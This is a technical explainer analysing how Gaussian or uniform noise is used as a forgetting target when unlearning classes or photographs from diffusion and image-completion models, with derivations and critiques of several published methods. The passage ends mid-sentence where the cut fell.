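# Gaussian noise as a forgetting target in generative models

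## What is a forgetting target?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses something it learned, without training a new model from scratch. In an image generator, engineers may want to remove a class of object, a painter's style, a famous face or a few particular training photographs. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means briefly training the finished model further with a new objective. The forgetting target is the output they choose for the model to produce when someone asks for the removed content. It may be a picture of something else, a more generic version of the same thing, or random noise, which looks like television static.

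### Why forget, and why not retrain

Image generators can reproduce some of their training pictures almost exactly, and training sets gathered from the web contain copyrighted work and personal photographs. *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues, 2025) cites several reasons to make a model forget training data: copyright lawsuits, European and Californian privacy laws that establish a "right to be forgotten", and the discovery of child sexual abuse material in LAION, a large public collection of web images. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) goes further than the law and argues that creators should be able to withdraw any image at any time. Other requests have little to do with one person's data, as when a company may want its model to stop drawing nudity.

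The cleanest way to make a model forget data is to delete the data and train again from scratch. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats the retrained model as the gold standard that faster methods are meant to approximate. Retraining takes too much computation to be routine. *Selective Amnesia* (Heng and Soh, 2023) adds that filtering billions of images is hard, and that each new request to forget something would require another full training run.

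The training data D consists of a forget set D_f, which the model should lose, and a retain set D_r, on which it should behave as before. If A is the training procedure, the original model is A(D) and the ideal is A(D_r). According to *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Dipta and colleagues, 2026), an unlearning method succeeds to the extent that its results follow the same probability distribution as A(D_r), with far less work than retraining on D_r.

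This definition suits data unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training examples. It is less suited to concept erasure, which aims to stop a model from producing a class, style, person or theme. *Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that similarity to a retrained model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for unlearning in generative models, because content can survive through paraphrases and neighbouring ideas after the exact training examples are gone.

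When Fan and colleagues retrained a small image generator without its airplane pictures and then prompted it for an airplane, it generated unrelated images. Similarly, Alberti and colleagues say that a model that has forgotten the handwritten digit 0 should generate a digit from 1 to 9 when prompted for a 0. These examples suggest that retraining would not produce noise, so anyone who chooses noise as the target needs a reason other than matching a retrained model.

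### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most work on forgetting targets in image generation concerns diffusion models, the family to which the text-to-image system Stable Diffusion belongs. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the version that most unlearning papers start from. Take a training picture x_0, stored as a long list of pixel values. Draw Gaussian noise ε of the same size, an independent random number for every value, with mean 0 and variance 1. Pick a step t between 1 and T and mix the two:

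x_t = √ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

A fixed schedule sets ᾱ_t. It starts close to 1, where x_t is almost the clean picture, and falls close to 0, where x_t is almost all noise. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, and with their schedule the picture's coefficient √ᾱ_t is below 0.01 at the last step.

A neural network ε_θ, with adjustable weights θ, receives the mixture x_t and the step t and has to work out which noise went in. Training lowers the average squared error of its guess:

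L(θ) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Predicting the noise also gives an estimate of the clean image, (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε_θ) / √ᾱ_t, by rearranging the mixing formula. The prediction cannot be perfect because many combinations of image and noise lead to the same x_t. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of all the noises that could have produced x_t, weighted by their probability, which *ReTrack* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) writes as E[ε | x_t, t]. A network trained on random labels with a squared error also learns their average.

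To make a new picture, the sampler starts from x_T, which is pure noise with no picture in it, and works backwards from t = T to t = 1:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t z

Here α_t is the single-step factor whose running product gives ᾱ_t, z is fresh noise, and σ_t sets its strength. Each step removes a little of the predicted noise and adds some new noise back, except the last step, which adds none and produces the final picture.

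To generate a requested image, the network takes a further input c, a class label or an encoded text prompt, and its prediction becomes ε_θ(x_t, c, t). *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced a technique that many unlearning methods later used. It sometimes replaces c with an empty token ∅ during training, so the same network also learns an unconditional prediction. Sampling combines the two predictions as (1 + w) ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − w ε_θ(x_t, ∅, t), and a larger w makes the image follow the request more closely. Stable Diffusion applies the same equations to a compressed code for the image instead of to its pixels.

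*Machine Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) studies generators that fill in a cropped or masked photograph instead of starting from a prompt. An encoder turns the visible part into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises it, and a decoder turns the vector into a full picture. Li and colleagues count a photograph as forgotten when the model can no longer rebuild it from the visible part. In such a model, the forgetting target can be a vector, with the decoder left unchanged.

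### Why raising the loss does not work

Two simple methods need no forgetting target. One continues ordinary training on the retain set alone, in the hope that the model forgets the rest. The other, gradient ascent, changes the weights to increase the loss on the forget set.

Alberti and colleagues tried both methods on a diffusion model that Ho and colleagues had trained on celebrity faces. They picked six faces, unlearned each in a separate run of 60 training steps, and averaged the results. To test whether the model still remembered a face, they added noise to it up to step 250, had the model remove the noise, and compared the result with the original using a copy-detection score. The score was 0.87 before unlearning and did not change after training on the retain set. Gradient ascent cut it to 0.02, but the model also lost its ability to generate other faces. Its FID, which measures distance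 from real images, rose from 30.3 to 334.3.

The loss function explains much of this. A squared error has a minimum of zero but no maximum, so gradient ascent on it never settles. Its gradient with respect to the prediction is 2(ε_θ − ε), so gradient ascent pushes the prediction directly away from the true noise, and the push strengthens as the distance grows. The damage spreads because the model uses the same weights for the retain set. Alberti and colleagues report that the predicted noise grows in magnitude until the model loses the retained data as well. Li and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of probability distributions. Infinitely many distributions are infinitely far from that of the forget set, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another), so maximizing the distance does not determine which of them the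 model should learn.

Language models behave the same way, although their usual loss, cross-entropy, has a different formula. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that weights and gradients can diverge during gradient ascent. In the experiments of *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), the loss on retained text exploded within tens of steps and the model ended up producing unintended noise.

Limiting how far the loss can rise did not prevent damage to other concepts when Kumari and colleagues tested a method of this kind on Stable Diffusion. Their comparison method stops raising the loss on the unwanted concept once it reaches 1, and it penalises any movement of the weights away from their original values. Pictures of neighbouring concepts still got worse. Heng and Soh trained a small generator of handwritten digits to reduce a lower bound on the probability of zeros while rehearsing the other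 digits. It went on drawing zeros while the other digits deteriorated. Part of the reason is specific to that kind of model, since reducing a lower bound on a probability need not reduce the probability itself. But the two failures together suggest that the lack of a cap is only part of the problem. Training a model to be wrong about a concept doesn't specify how it should be wrong, and many of the ways to be wrong do harm elsewhere.

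A forgetting target supplies the direction and an end point. Write τ for the target, c_f for a forgotten class or prompt and c_r for a retained one. A typical objective is then

E ‖ε_θ(x_t, c_f, t) − τ‖² + λ E ‖ε_θ(x_t, c_r, t) − ε‖²

and the engineer minimises both terms. The first pulls the model's response to forgotten content towards τ, and the pull weakens as the response gets closer. The second is ordinary training on the retain set, with λ setting its weight. Neither term can run off to infinity. The values of τ often come from a frozen model, an unchanged copy of the original that engineers keep beside the one they are altering.

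Forgetting can damage a model even when it has a target, so the choice of τ matters. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) observes that when a concept and its replacement are far apart in the model's internal representation, moving from one to the other takes large changes to the weights, which can degrade everything else.

### The candidates

Kumari and colleagues ask "what should be generated instead?" and answer with a more general concept. A prompt for Grumpy Cat, an internet celebrity, should yield an ordinary cat, and a prompt for a Van Gogh should yield a painting in no particular style. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) turns this into a fixed rule. The target for an artist's style is always "a painting". The target for an object is its parent category or, if it has no clear parent, a distinctly different member of the same category.

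Fan and colleagues train the model so that its prediction under the label "airplane" matches its prediction under the label of another class. Any such meaningful replacement, whether a sibling class or a broader concept, is a substitute target, which many papers call an anchor.

The unconditional prediction ε_θ(x_t, ∅, t) is another possible target, and any model trained in Ho and Salimans's way already provides it. Using it treats the forgotten prompt as if the user had typed nothing. *AutoAnchor* (Wen, Zeng and Ding, 2026) classes methods of this kind as "anchor-free". They include Erased Stable Diffusion, an early and much-copied method that steers the model away from the concept along the difference between its predictions with and without the concept. In data unlearning, where there is often no prompt to redirect, Shi and colleagues use the retained pictures that most resemble the forgotten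 one as targets.

The target can also be noise. *Unleashing Uncertainty* (Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion model to produce Gaussian noise whenever the user asks for the forgotten class. With this target, nobody has to judge which replacement is suitable, and the noise contains no trace of the forgotten content. Noise is not the usual target for text-to-image models. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) describes the leading methods for these models as typically raising the generation error or mapping the concept to a safe stand-in, such as "nudity" to "person".

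Every diffusion model trains on noise and starts sampling from it, including one that has forgotten nothing. In ordinary training, the label ε is the noise that was mixed into the input x_t, so the input contains evidence about the label, and an accurate prediction can be used to recover a picture. Noise used as a forgetting target instead replaces information about the forgotten picture. It can serve as the training image, the label or the input to a frozen model. Not everything called noise in this literature is a forgetting target. One of Kumari and colleagues' two variants is called "noise-based concept ablation", but it trains with the ordinary loss on pictures of ordinary cats under Grumpy Cat prompts, so its target is a substitute. The noise in the subtitle of *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* is the sampler's random starting point.

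### How researchers measure forgetting

The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. Researchers pass both sets through a standard image-recognition network and measure how far apart the resulting features are. A lower FID means a closer match. In class-erasure experiments, they usually compute it on the retained classes to check whether the erasure made those images worse.

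Unlearning accuracy is the share of images generated for the forgotten class that a separate classifier does not recognise as that class. It depends on the classifier's biases, and Spartalis and colleagues found one that classified noise as birds.

Classifier entropy measures how uncertain the classifier is about the generated images. It is −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the probability the classifier gives to class i, averaged over the images. With ten classes, the maximum is 2.30, when every class has a probability of 0.1. The measure suits noise targets but underrates forgetting with other targets. For example, a model that draws a clear truck when asked for an airplane has stopped drawing airplanes, but it still scores close to zero.

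Researchers commonly measure forgetting in text-to-image models with CLIP, a network that places pictures and captions in a shared space, with matching pairs close together. Kumari and colleagues measure the similarity between a generated picture and the text of the erased concept, where lower is better. They repeat the measurement for neighbouring concepts, such as other breeds of cat, where the similarity should stay high.

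## Where does the noise go, and what does the model then produce?

Each of the three uses of noise as a forgetting target has its own training loss and trains the model to respond differently. In the losses, n is the noise that replaces something about the forgotten content, x_f is a forgotten picture, and ε, as before, is the noise that training mixes into a picture.

With noise as training image, n takes the place of the picture before the mixing, and everything else about training stays ordinary:

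E ‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t n + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε, c_f, t)‖²

With noise as label, the network still receives the forgotten picture mixed with ε, but the correct answer is now n:

E ‖n − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t x_f + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε, c_f, t)‖²

Noise as input to the frozen model is easiest to write for generators that complete a photograph. Let v(x) be the visible part of a picture x, g_θ the encoder under training and g_0 its frozen copy. The loss is then

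E ‖g_θ(v(x_f)) − g_0(v(n))‖

Heng and Soh put the noise in the training image, Spartalis and colleagues in the label, and Li and colleagues in the frozen model's input.

The formulas matter because verbal descriptions often obscure where the noise goes. In *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models*, Wu, Le and colleagues (2024) say that one version of their method, EraseDiff, uses uniform noise "like SA", meaning Heng and Soh's Selective Amnesia, but EraseDiff puts that noise in the label. *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) describes EraseDiff's target as "a randomly sampled noisy image", which again sounds like a training image. Li and colleagues describe their comparison method, "noisy label", as treating Gaussian noise as the true picture. Their formula for diffusion models gives the network pure noise as input and trains it to predict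 a separate, unrelated noise, so in practice this method also uses noise as the label.

The conclusions below follow from the loss functions rather than from experiments. They assume a network flexible enough and trained long enough to reach the minimum of its forgetting loss.

### Noise as training image

Here the noise is new training data. A diffusion model trained on pictures of noise learns to draw noise, just as it would learn to draw cats from pictures of cats.

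The Gaussian case can be solved exactly. If n and ε are independent and every value in them has variance 1, the mixture x_t = √ᾱ_t n + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε has variance ᾱ_t + (1 − ᾱ_t) = 1 at every step. The covariance between ε and x_t is √(1 − ᾱ_t). For Gaussian variables with mean 0, the best guess of one from the other is the covariance divided by the variance, times the observed value:

E[ε | x_t] = √(1 − ᾱ_t) x_t

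Now put this prediction into the standard sampler, writing β_t for 1 − α_t. The square roots cancel:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t)(x_t − β_t x_t) + σ_t z = √α_t x_t + σ_t z

If σ_t² = β_t, the new variance is α_t + β_t = 1. Each step therefore keeps the noise variance at 1, except the last, which adds no noise and leaves a variance of 0.9999. Wu and colleagues give a slightly smaller σ_t², equal to β_t(1 − ᾱ_{t−1})/(1 − ᾱ_t). With that choice and the usual schedule, the final variance is about 1% below 1.

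So this model generates pictures of noise. Almost all of the final pattern comes from the fresh noise the sampler adds, because the steps together multiply the starting noise by √ᾱ_T, or about 0.006. Clipping the result to the pixel range of −1 to 1 sets about 32% of the values to −1 or 1 and leaves the rest unchanged.

Heng and Soh use uniform noise over the pixel values instead of Gaussian noise. The best prediction is then no longer a fixed multiple of x_t, but the model still learns to generate the target noise, and the uniform values don't pile up at the extremes. With either kind of noise, the pixels of n are independent, so the best prediction for a pixel depends on that pixel alone, and the network has to stop using the surrounding pixels whenever it receives the forgotten label.

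### Noise as label

Suppose n is independent of everything the network receives, and call its mean μ. For any response f(x_t), the expected squared error splits in two:

E ‖n − f(x_t)‖² = E ‖n − μ‖² + E ‖μ − f(x_t)‖²

The cross term vanishes because n − μ averages to zero for every input. The network cannot change the first part. The second part is zero when f(x_t) = μ for every input, so the best output is a constant. Similarly, the guess that minimizes the expected squared error on a die roll is always 3.5, even though no die shows 3.5.

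The constant is 0 for labels from N(0, I) and 0.5 for the uniform labels on [0, 1] that Wu and colleagues specify in EraseDiff's noise version. With Gaussian labels, the loss starts near 2 per value, because the original network's predictions have a mean square of nearly 1 and are unrelated to the labels, and it can't fall below 1.

A network that always predicts 0 is treating its input as a clean picture. The sampler then has nothing to subtract:

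x_{t−1} = x_t/√α_t + σ_t z

The sampler divides by √α_t to undo the shrinking caused by mixing noise into the picture during training. In normal sampling, subtracting the predicted noise limits the growth this division causes. Without the subtraction, the values grow a little at each step.

The usual schedule has 1,000 steps, with β_t rising linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02, which makes ᾱ_T about 4.04 × 10⁻⁵. With a deterministic sampler (σ_t = 0), each step enlarges the values by about 1% at the noisy end and by almost nothing at the clean end. Together, the steps multiply the starting values by 1/√ᾱ_T, or about 157. A value therefore stays between −1 and 1 only if it starts within 1/157 of zero, which happens for about 0.5% of draws from a standard normal distribution. Clipping sets the other 99.5% or so to −1 or 1. In a colour picture, nearly every pixel then has each of its three channels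 fully on or fully off, so the result is a speckle of eight colours.

The standard sampler, which adds fresh noise as it runs, raises the final spread to about 220 and gives a similar speckle. Many implementations also clip the estimated clean picture at every step, which prevents most of the growth, so the 99.5% applies only to samplers without clipping. In Stable Diffusion the values form a compressed code, and the loss does not determine what the decoder produces from a code that far out of range.

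In this placement, the network has stopped removing noise rather than learned to draw it, and the sampler supplies the randomness. Spartalis and colleagues similarly describe their method as halting the denoising process, although they also say that the model generates Gaussian noise. An unclipped sample would be Gaussian, with a spread of more than 100, but the clipped image that a user sees would consist almost entirely of extreme values.

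The label in their formula is ε_T, which they define as the cumulative noise in the final state of the diffusion process, but they don't say how it relates to the noise already in x_t. If ε_T were the same noise that made x_t, the loss would be ordinary training on the forgotten class, and the model would forget nothing. If it is a separate draw, the best prediction is 0. Taken literally, the definition might also mean the total noise after x_t has gone through the remaining steps. With the usual schedule, the correlation between ε_T and the noise in x_t would then be about 0.02 at step 500 and 0.39 at step 900. The best prediction would still be close to 0 for most of the process, with some real denoising at the noisiest steps.

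Uniform labels add a bias. When the network always predicts 0.5, the standard sampler subtracts a little from every value at every step. These shifts total about 157, compared with a spread of about 220, so roughly three quarters of the values end at the dark extreme and a quarter at the bright one. Centring the uniform noise on zero would remove this bias.

Heng and Soh sample their diffusion models with guidance, which changes the result again. If noise labels have driven the prediction for the forgotten class to 0, the guided prediction reduces to −w ε_θ(x_t, ∅, t), and the sampler adds the noise that the unconditional prediction would normally remove. The values should then grow even faster, at least in the first steps. When noise is the training image instead, the effect is milder. At the noisy end, the conditional and unconditional predictions nearly agree, so guidance has little to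 amplify. Towards the clean end, the conditional prediction attributes less of the picture to noise than the unconditional one does. Guidance amplifies this difference, which leaves more noise in the picture and raises its contrast.

### The same label in a model that outputs a picture

In a diffusion model, the label represents the noise in a picture, and a constant label still leads to an image that looks like noise. Other generators output the picture directly, so by the averaging argument they should produce a blank image.

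Choi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, study generators that turn starting noise into a picture in a single pass. For comparison they adapt Selective Amnesia and SalUn, the method of Fan and colleagues, to these generators. They use a classifier to find starting noises s that lead to the forgotten class, and then train the generator G_θ on

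E ‖G_θ(s) − n‖²

with Gaussian n. Their stated purpose is to force the generator to output pure random noise. But if training draws n afresh each time, the best output is its mean, 0, which is a flat mid-grey picture. The loss also differs from both of the originals. Selective Amnesia puts noise in the training image, and SalUn uses the prediction for another class. A poor result for these baselines is therefore weak evidence against Selective Amnesia's own placement.

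Choi and colleagues report that their baselines produce corrupted images rather than flat grey ones. This does not contradict the derivation, because they also train on images of the other classes and weight that loss term far more heavily (0.5 or 5) than the noise term (0.05 or 0.1). The adapted methods also restrict how the model's weights can change. Adapted SalUn, for example, updates only 5% of them.

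Li and colleagues' "noisy label" baseline has the same weakness when they apply it to a masked autoencoder, a network that fills in missing patches of a photograph. The loss is the distance between the completed picture and fresh Gaussian noise. They scale pictures so that 0 is the average value, so the best completion is a patch of average colour. This averaging argument depends on a loss that measures distance from a particular noise sample, so it does not apply to their version for VQ-GAN, a generator that trains against a second network called a discriminator. The discriminator judges whether an output looks like the target pictures, and a flat grey patch does not look like noise.

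### Noise as input to the frozen model

Li and colleagues pass the noise through a network before using it as a target. At each training step they draw new noise n, remove part of it as they would with a photograph, and pass the rest through the frozen encoder. The encoder being trained must produce the resulting vector when it receives the visible part of a photograph it is meant to forget.

The vector changes with every draw of n and is unrelated to the photograph, so the averaging argument applies again, except that Li and colleagues use the distance itself rather than its square. Squaring makes distant targets pull harder than near ones, and the best response is the mean. Without squaring, every target pulls with the same strength, so the best response is the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to all the targets. The geometric median is less sensitive to outliers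 than the mean, but the two coincide when the targets are distributed symmetrically.

A fully trained encoder would therefore give every forgotten photograph the same vector, the centre of the frozen encoder's outputs for noise. The loss does not measure the picture that the unchanged decoder makes from that vector. If the frozen encoder gives similar vectors for all noise, the centre is close to a typical output, and the decoder should fill the gap much as it would for a picture of noise. If the outputs are spread out, the centre may resemble none of them. How tightly they cluster depends on the encoder and has to be measured.

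Li and colleagues also test a simpler baseline that omits the frozen model and trains the encoder to match a Gaussian vector directly. This baseline uses noise as the label for an internal response, and the noise is centred on the zero vector. The decoder may never have received anything like a zero vector, so its output is even harder to predict.

The method is different for diffusion models. A diffusion model that completes pictures receives the visible part of the photograph and a noisy version of the whole photograph, which it gradually cleans up. Li and colleagues replace only the noisy version with n. The frozen encoder still receives the visible part of the forgotten photograph, so the target differs from one photograph to the next, and the model's best response is a separate centre for each visible part.

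Even so, the loss can prevent the model from restoring the photograph. The target depends on the new draw n, not on the noise in the trained network's input, so the best output doesn't depend on that input. The decoder gets all its information from the encoder, so it can't predict the actual noise accurately without features that describe it. Much of the noise then stays in the picture, as with noise as label. This would explain why Li and colleagues see random noise where the model should have filled in forgotten photographs, but it also means that their target still contains information about those photographs.

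### Fixed noise and redrawn noise

The averaging argument holds only if the noise changes from one training step to the next. If the engineer draws a single noise vector r at the start and uses it as the label throughout, the mean of the labels is r, so the network can match it exactly and the loss can fall to zero.

With a fixed noise pattern r as the target, a generator that outputs a picture directly produces the same picture of static every time instead of flat grey. In a diffusion model, the sampler keeps subtracting r, so a negative of r shows through every sample. Where r is 1, for example, the standard sampler would end at the dark extreme about 92% of the time. Methods for language models often use a fixed random vector.

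If each forgotten picture has its own fixed noise vector as a target, the network has to recognise which picture it is receiving and recall the matching vector. A large enough network can do this with enough training, but it then has to keep telling the forgotten pictures apart, even though it is meant to forget them. Early in training, or on pictures of the same class that were not in the forget set, its output should be closer to the average of the vectors.

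When the training images are themselves noise, the effects of fixed and redrawn noise are reversed. If the noise is redrawn, the model learns to generate new noise images. If the training image is a single fixed noise image n, the network can calculate the noise mixed into it exactly, as (x_t − √ᾱ_t n)/√(1 − ᾱ_t), and the model learns to reproduce n.

The substitute targets that most text-to-image methods use raise none of these problems. Sarwar and colleagues write the usual forgetting loss for diffusion models with a target ε̃(x_t, t), which a second model computes from the same noisy picture that the network being trained receives. The same input always gives the same target, so there are no differing targets to average.

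### When training stops early

Unlearning runs are short, and few will reach the minimum of the forgetting loss. Wu and colleagues train for around 300 steps on small colour images, Spartalis and colleagues for 1,000, and Heng and Soh for 20,000.

With redrawn noise labels and a squared error, the average gradient is the same as if every label were the constant μ. Redrawing makes individual steps more erratic but does not change where they lead on average. For Gaussian labels, a simple model of partial training is a network whose prediction has shrunk to a fraction k of its original size. At the noisy end of the process the original prediction is nearly x_t itself, so each step of the standard sampler multiplies the current values by about

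1 + β_t (½ − k)

When k is above one half, the noise still decays, but more slowly than it should, and the sampler can probably form a recognisable but grainy picture. When k is below one half, the noise grows. Under this simplified model, forgetting should set in fairly abruptly as training goes on. Real networks won't shrink all their predictions evenly, so the threshold is only a rough guide.

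Training can also be further along at some diffusion steps than at others. Spartalis and colleagues weight the forgetting loss by exp(−λt/T), which gives more weight to steps with little noise. Because the network receives t as an input, this weighting doesn't change the best prediction at each step, but predictions at the noisiest steps approach it more slowly. With λ = 1, the weight at the noisiest step, t = T, is still 0.37. When they made the weights fall faster, more information about the class survived. That fits the derivation, since sampling starts at the noisiest steps, where predictions left over from the original model can still set the layout of the forgotten object.

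The table lists the best responses for training that draws new Gaussian noise at each step. Its pictures are for sampling without guidance and without clipping between steps.

| Placement | What the network receives | Target | Best response | Resulting picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image | A picture of noise mixed with ε | ε | √(1 − ᾱ_t) x_t | New noise with a spread of 1 |
| Label, in a diffusion model | A forgotten picture mixed with ε | n | 0 | Amplified noise, almost all at the extremes |
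| Label, in a model that outputs the picture | A starting noise or part of a photograph | n | 0 | Flat grey or average colour |
| Input to the frozen model | The visible part of a forgotten photograph | The frozen encoder's response to n | The centre of those responses | Depends on the decoder |

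## Do the theoretical arguments for noise hold?

The papers that introduced the three placements each give a mathematical reason for choosing a noise target. Heng and Soh's theorem is correct, but it supports almost any target. Li and colleagues rely on a false lemma, and Spartalis and colleagues bound a quantity that has little to do with erasing a class.

Much of the argument concerns the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

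D(p‖q) = E_p[log p(x) − log q(x)]

The average is over draws from p. The divergence is zero when p and q are the same, and infinite when q gives zero probability to something that p produces. Swapping p and q generally changes the value.

### Making the forgotten data less likely

Heng and Soh look for the weights that are most probable given the retain set alone. Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | D_r) = −log p(D_f | θ) + log p(θ | D_f, D_r) + constant

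They approximate the second term with a penalty for moving weights away from their original values, which is stronger for weights that affect the output more. The first term then pushes the model to make the forgotten data less likely. This push towards ever lower likelihood comes from the approximation, because in the exact formula the second term contains +log p(D_f | θ), which cancels the first.

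Since reducing a lower bound on the likelihood did not work, they train the model in the ordinary way on a surrogate distribution q, which replaces the true distribution p of the forgotten pictures. Theorem 1 assumes that q differs from p and that the original weights θ* reproduce the training distribution exactly. If θ_q are the weights that best fit the surrogate, then

E_p[log p(x | θ_q, c_f)] ≤ E_p[log p(x | θ*, c_f)]

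Corollary 1 adds the assumption that the new model fits the surrogate exactly. The average log-likelihood of the forgotten pictures then falls by D(p‖q).

In the proof, the left side minus the right equals the divergence from p to the original model minus the divergence from p to the new model. The first divergence is zero by assumption, and the second can't be negative. This doesn't depend on the surrogate, so if the original model matches p, any other weights also satisfy the inequality, including random ones.

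The corollary does distinguish between targets, since a more distant q lowers the likelihood further. Heng and Soh suggest uniform noise because it is easy to sample and seems far from natural images, which are structured and have low entropy (a measure of unpredictability). With N possible pictures, the divergence from p to uniform noise is exactly log N − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the forgotten class. This is large but finite, because uniform noise gives every possible picture, including the forgotten ones, the same tiny probability. A target consisting only of trucks would be infinitely far from a class of airplanes, so by this measure it is a better target than noise.

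A target can be far from the forgotten data without being noisier than the data, as a one-dimensional example shows. If the forgotten data follow N(0, 1), a Gaussian target with the same mean and five times the standard deviation has a divergence of 1.13, in natural-log units. A target with the original standard deviation and a mean shifted by five standard deviations has a divergence of 12.5.

Heng and Soh leave the choice of q to the user, and with Stable Diffusion they use ordinary pictures instead of noise. Their theorem also doesn't protect the retain set, because θ_q is fitted only to the forgotten label. A model that had lost every other class could still satisfy it. In practice they add the weight penalty and train on pictures of the other classes generated by the original model, but the weights that maximise this combined objective need not be θ_q, so Corollary 1 no longer gives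 the size of the drop.

### Is Gaussian noise the furthest target?

Li and colleagues want the completed versions of forgotten photographs to follow a distribution as far as possible from that of the originals. Because the divergence can be infinite, they consider only distributions with the same mean and covariance matrix Σ as the originals, and they set the mean to zero. Their Lemma 1 states that among these the Gaussian N(0, Σ) diverges most from the forgotten data.

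A one-variable example refutes this. If the forgotten data follow N(0, 1), the Gaussian with the same mean and variance is also N(0, 1), so the divergence is 0, the smallest possible value. The uniform distribution between −√3 and √3 has the same mean and variance, but its density is zero outside that interval, where about 8.3% of the forgotten data fall, so the divergence is infinite. The claim also fails when the divergence is finite, since a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance is positive everywhere and has a divergence of 0.056.

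The lemma also fails for data that are not Gaussian. A fair coin flip between −1 and 1 has mean 0 and variance 1, and every continuous distribution has an infinite divergence to it. The same construction works in any number of dimensions. Whenever the Gaussian has a finite divergence from the forgotten data, some other distribution with the same mean and covariance has a larger divergence. If the Gaussian's divergence is infinite, it ties with many others.

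The textbook that Li and colleagues cite, Cover and Thomas's *Elements of Information Theory*, proves something different: among distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian has the greatest entropy. For any such distribution P with a density,

D(P‖N(0, Σ)) = h(N(0, Σ)) − h(P)

where h is the entropy of a continuous distribution. This compares different distributions P with one fixed Gaussian. The lemma needs the opposite comparison, between one fixed data distribution and different targets.

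Feng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models via ε-Constrained Optimization*, restate the lemma as a "divergence upper bound" and build a method on it that lets the user set how complete the forgetting should be. Their analysis of the trade-off between forgetting and retention doesn't need the lemma. But they measure complete forgetting by closeness to Gaussian noise, which is not the same as distance from the forgotten data.

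The remaining argument is that Gaussian noise has the least structure for a given covariance. In practice, though, Li and colleagues do not match the covariance. Storing the covariance matrix Σ for a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels would take about 144 gigabytes, so they replace it with the identity matrix, which makes all the values independent. They justify this with three collections of small pictures in which most of the covariances were close to zero. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually strongly correlated, so independent noise is a poor match. This mismatch also undermines their argument that matching statistics protect privacy by making it hard to tell whether a generated image belongs to the forget set.

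Li and colleagues expect the exact Σ to make forgetting more effective. The entropy argument suggests the opposite, because correlations between values reduce the noise's entropy if the variance of each value is fixed. Noise with the exact covariance would also keep some of the structure of the forgotten photographs, such as which areas tend to be bright together.

Gaussian noise has the greatest entropy for a given variance, but if the range of pixel values is fixed instead, the greatest entropy comes from uniform noise, which Heng and Soh use.

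### Information about the noise and information about the picture

Li and colleagues still need a loss they can compute, since the KL divergence between distributions of whole images is usually intractable. Diffusion models are an exception because each sampling step is Gaussian. *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* (2025) describes how earlier work used this property to turn the divergence into a squared error between means. This explains why the loss is a squared error, but not the choice of target.

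Li and colleagues propose a method that also covers other models. It maximises the mutual information between the noise n and the completed forgotten picture X̂_f. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Maximising it is different from making the output follow the noise distribution. For example, an output equal to n/2 carries all the information in n but has the wrong spread. A separate draw of Gaussian noise has the right distribution but carries no information about n.

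Their Theorem 1 assumes that the original model reconstructs pictures perfectly, that the decoder stays fixed, and that every encoder output has length 1. For K pairs of forgotten pictures and noise samples, it states

I(n; X̂_f) ≥ log K − E[(1/K) Σ_i log(e^(δ_i²/2 − 1) Σ_j e^(δ_j + F_ij))]

Here δ_i is the distance between the trained encoder's output for picture i and the frozen encoder's output for noise sample i. F_ij measures the similarity between the frozen encoder's outputs for noise samples i and j. Reducing the distances raises the right-hand side, so the authors conclude that training increases the mutual information.

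Training can't increase the mutual information I(n; X̂_f) between the noise n and the model's output, because the trained network never receives n. Training pairs each forgotten photograph with an independent noise sample, so the finished model's output is independent of new noise and I(n; X̂_f) is zero whatever the weights. The proof relies on InfoNCE, a standard lower bound that requires pairs from the joint distribution of the two variables. With independent pairs, the bound can't exceed zero, so training can only bring a negative bound closer to zero. The bound reaches zero if, for example, the frozen encoder maps all noise to one vector and the trained encoder outputs that same vector, which makes every δ_i equal to 0 and every F_ij equal to 1.

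The loss is still useful, for a different reason. In models that complete a picture in one pass, its best solution gives every forgotten photograph the same vector, so the decoder's output can't depend on which photograph went in. The mutual information between the original photograph and its completion, I(X_f; X̂_f), therefore falls to zero, and this is the information that forgetting should remove.

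Any other constant vector would remove it too. *Representation Unlearning* (2026) aims directly at erasing information about the forget set from a network's internal representation, and it uses no noise target. Its loss pulls the forgotten examples towards a common centre of the class prototypes. Noise may still be a convenient way to choose the vector, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer it.

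The information shared with the inputs is zero only at the minimum of the loss. Two vectors can be close together and still share a lot of information with the inputs. If the encoder's output still shifts by a thousandth from one photograph to another, the shift could in principle identify the photograph, even if it doesn't affect the existing decoder's output.

### What Fano's inequality bounds

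Spartalis and colleagues treat generation as a chain from a training picture x, through the diffusion model, to a reconstruction x̂. Fano's inequality then sets a minimum for the probability P_e that the reconstruction is wrong:

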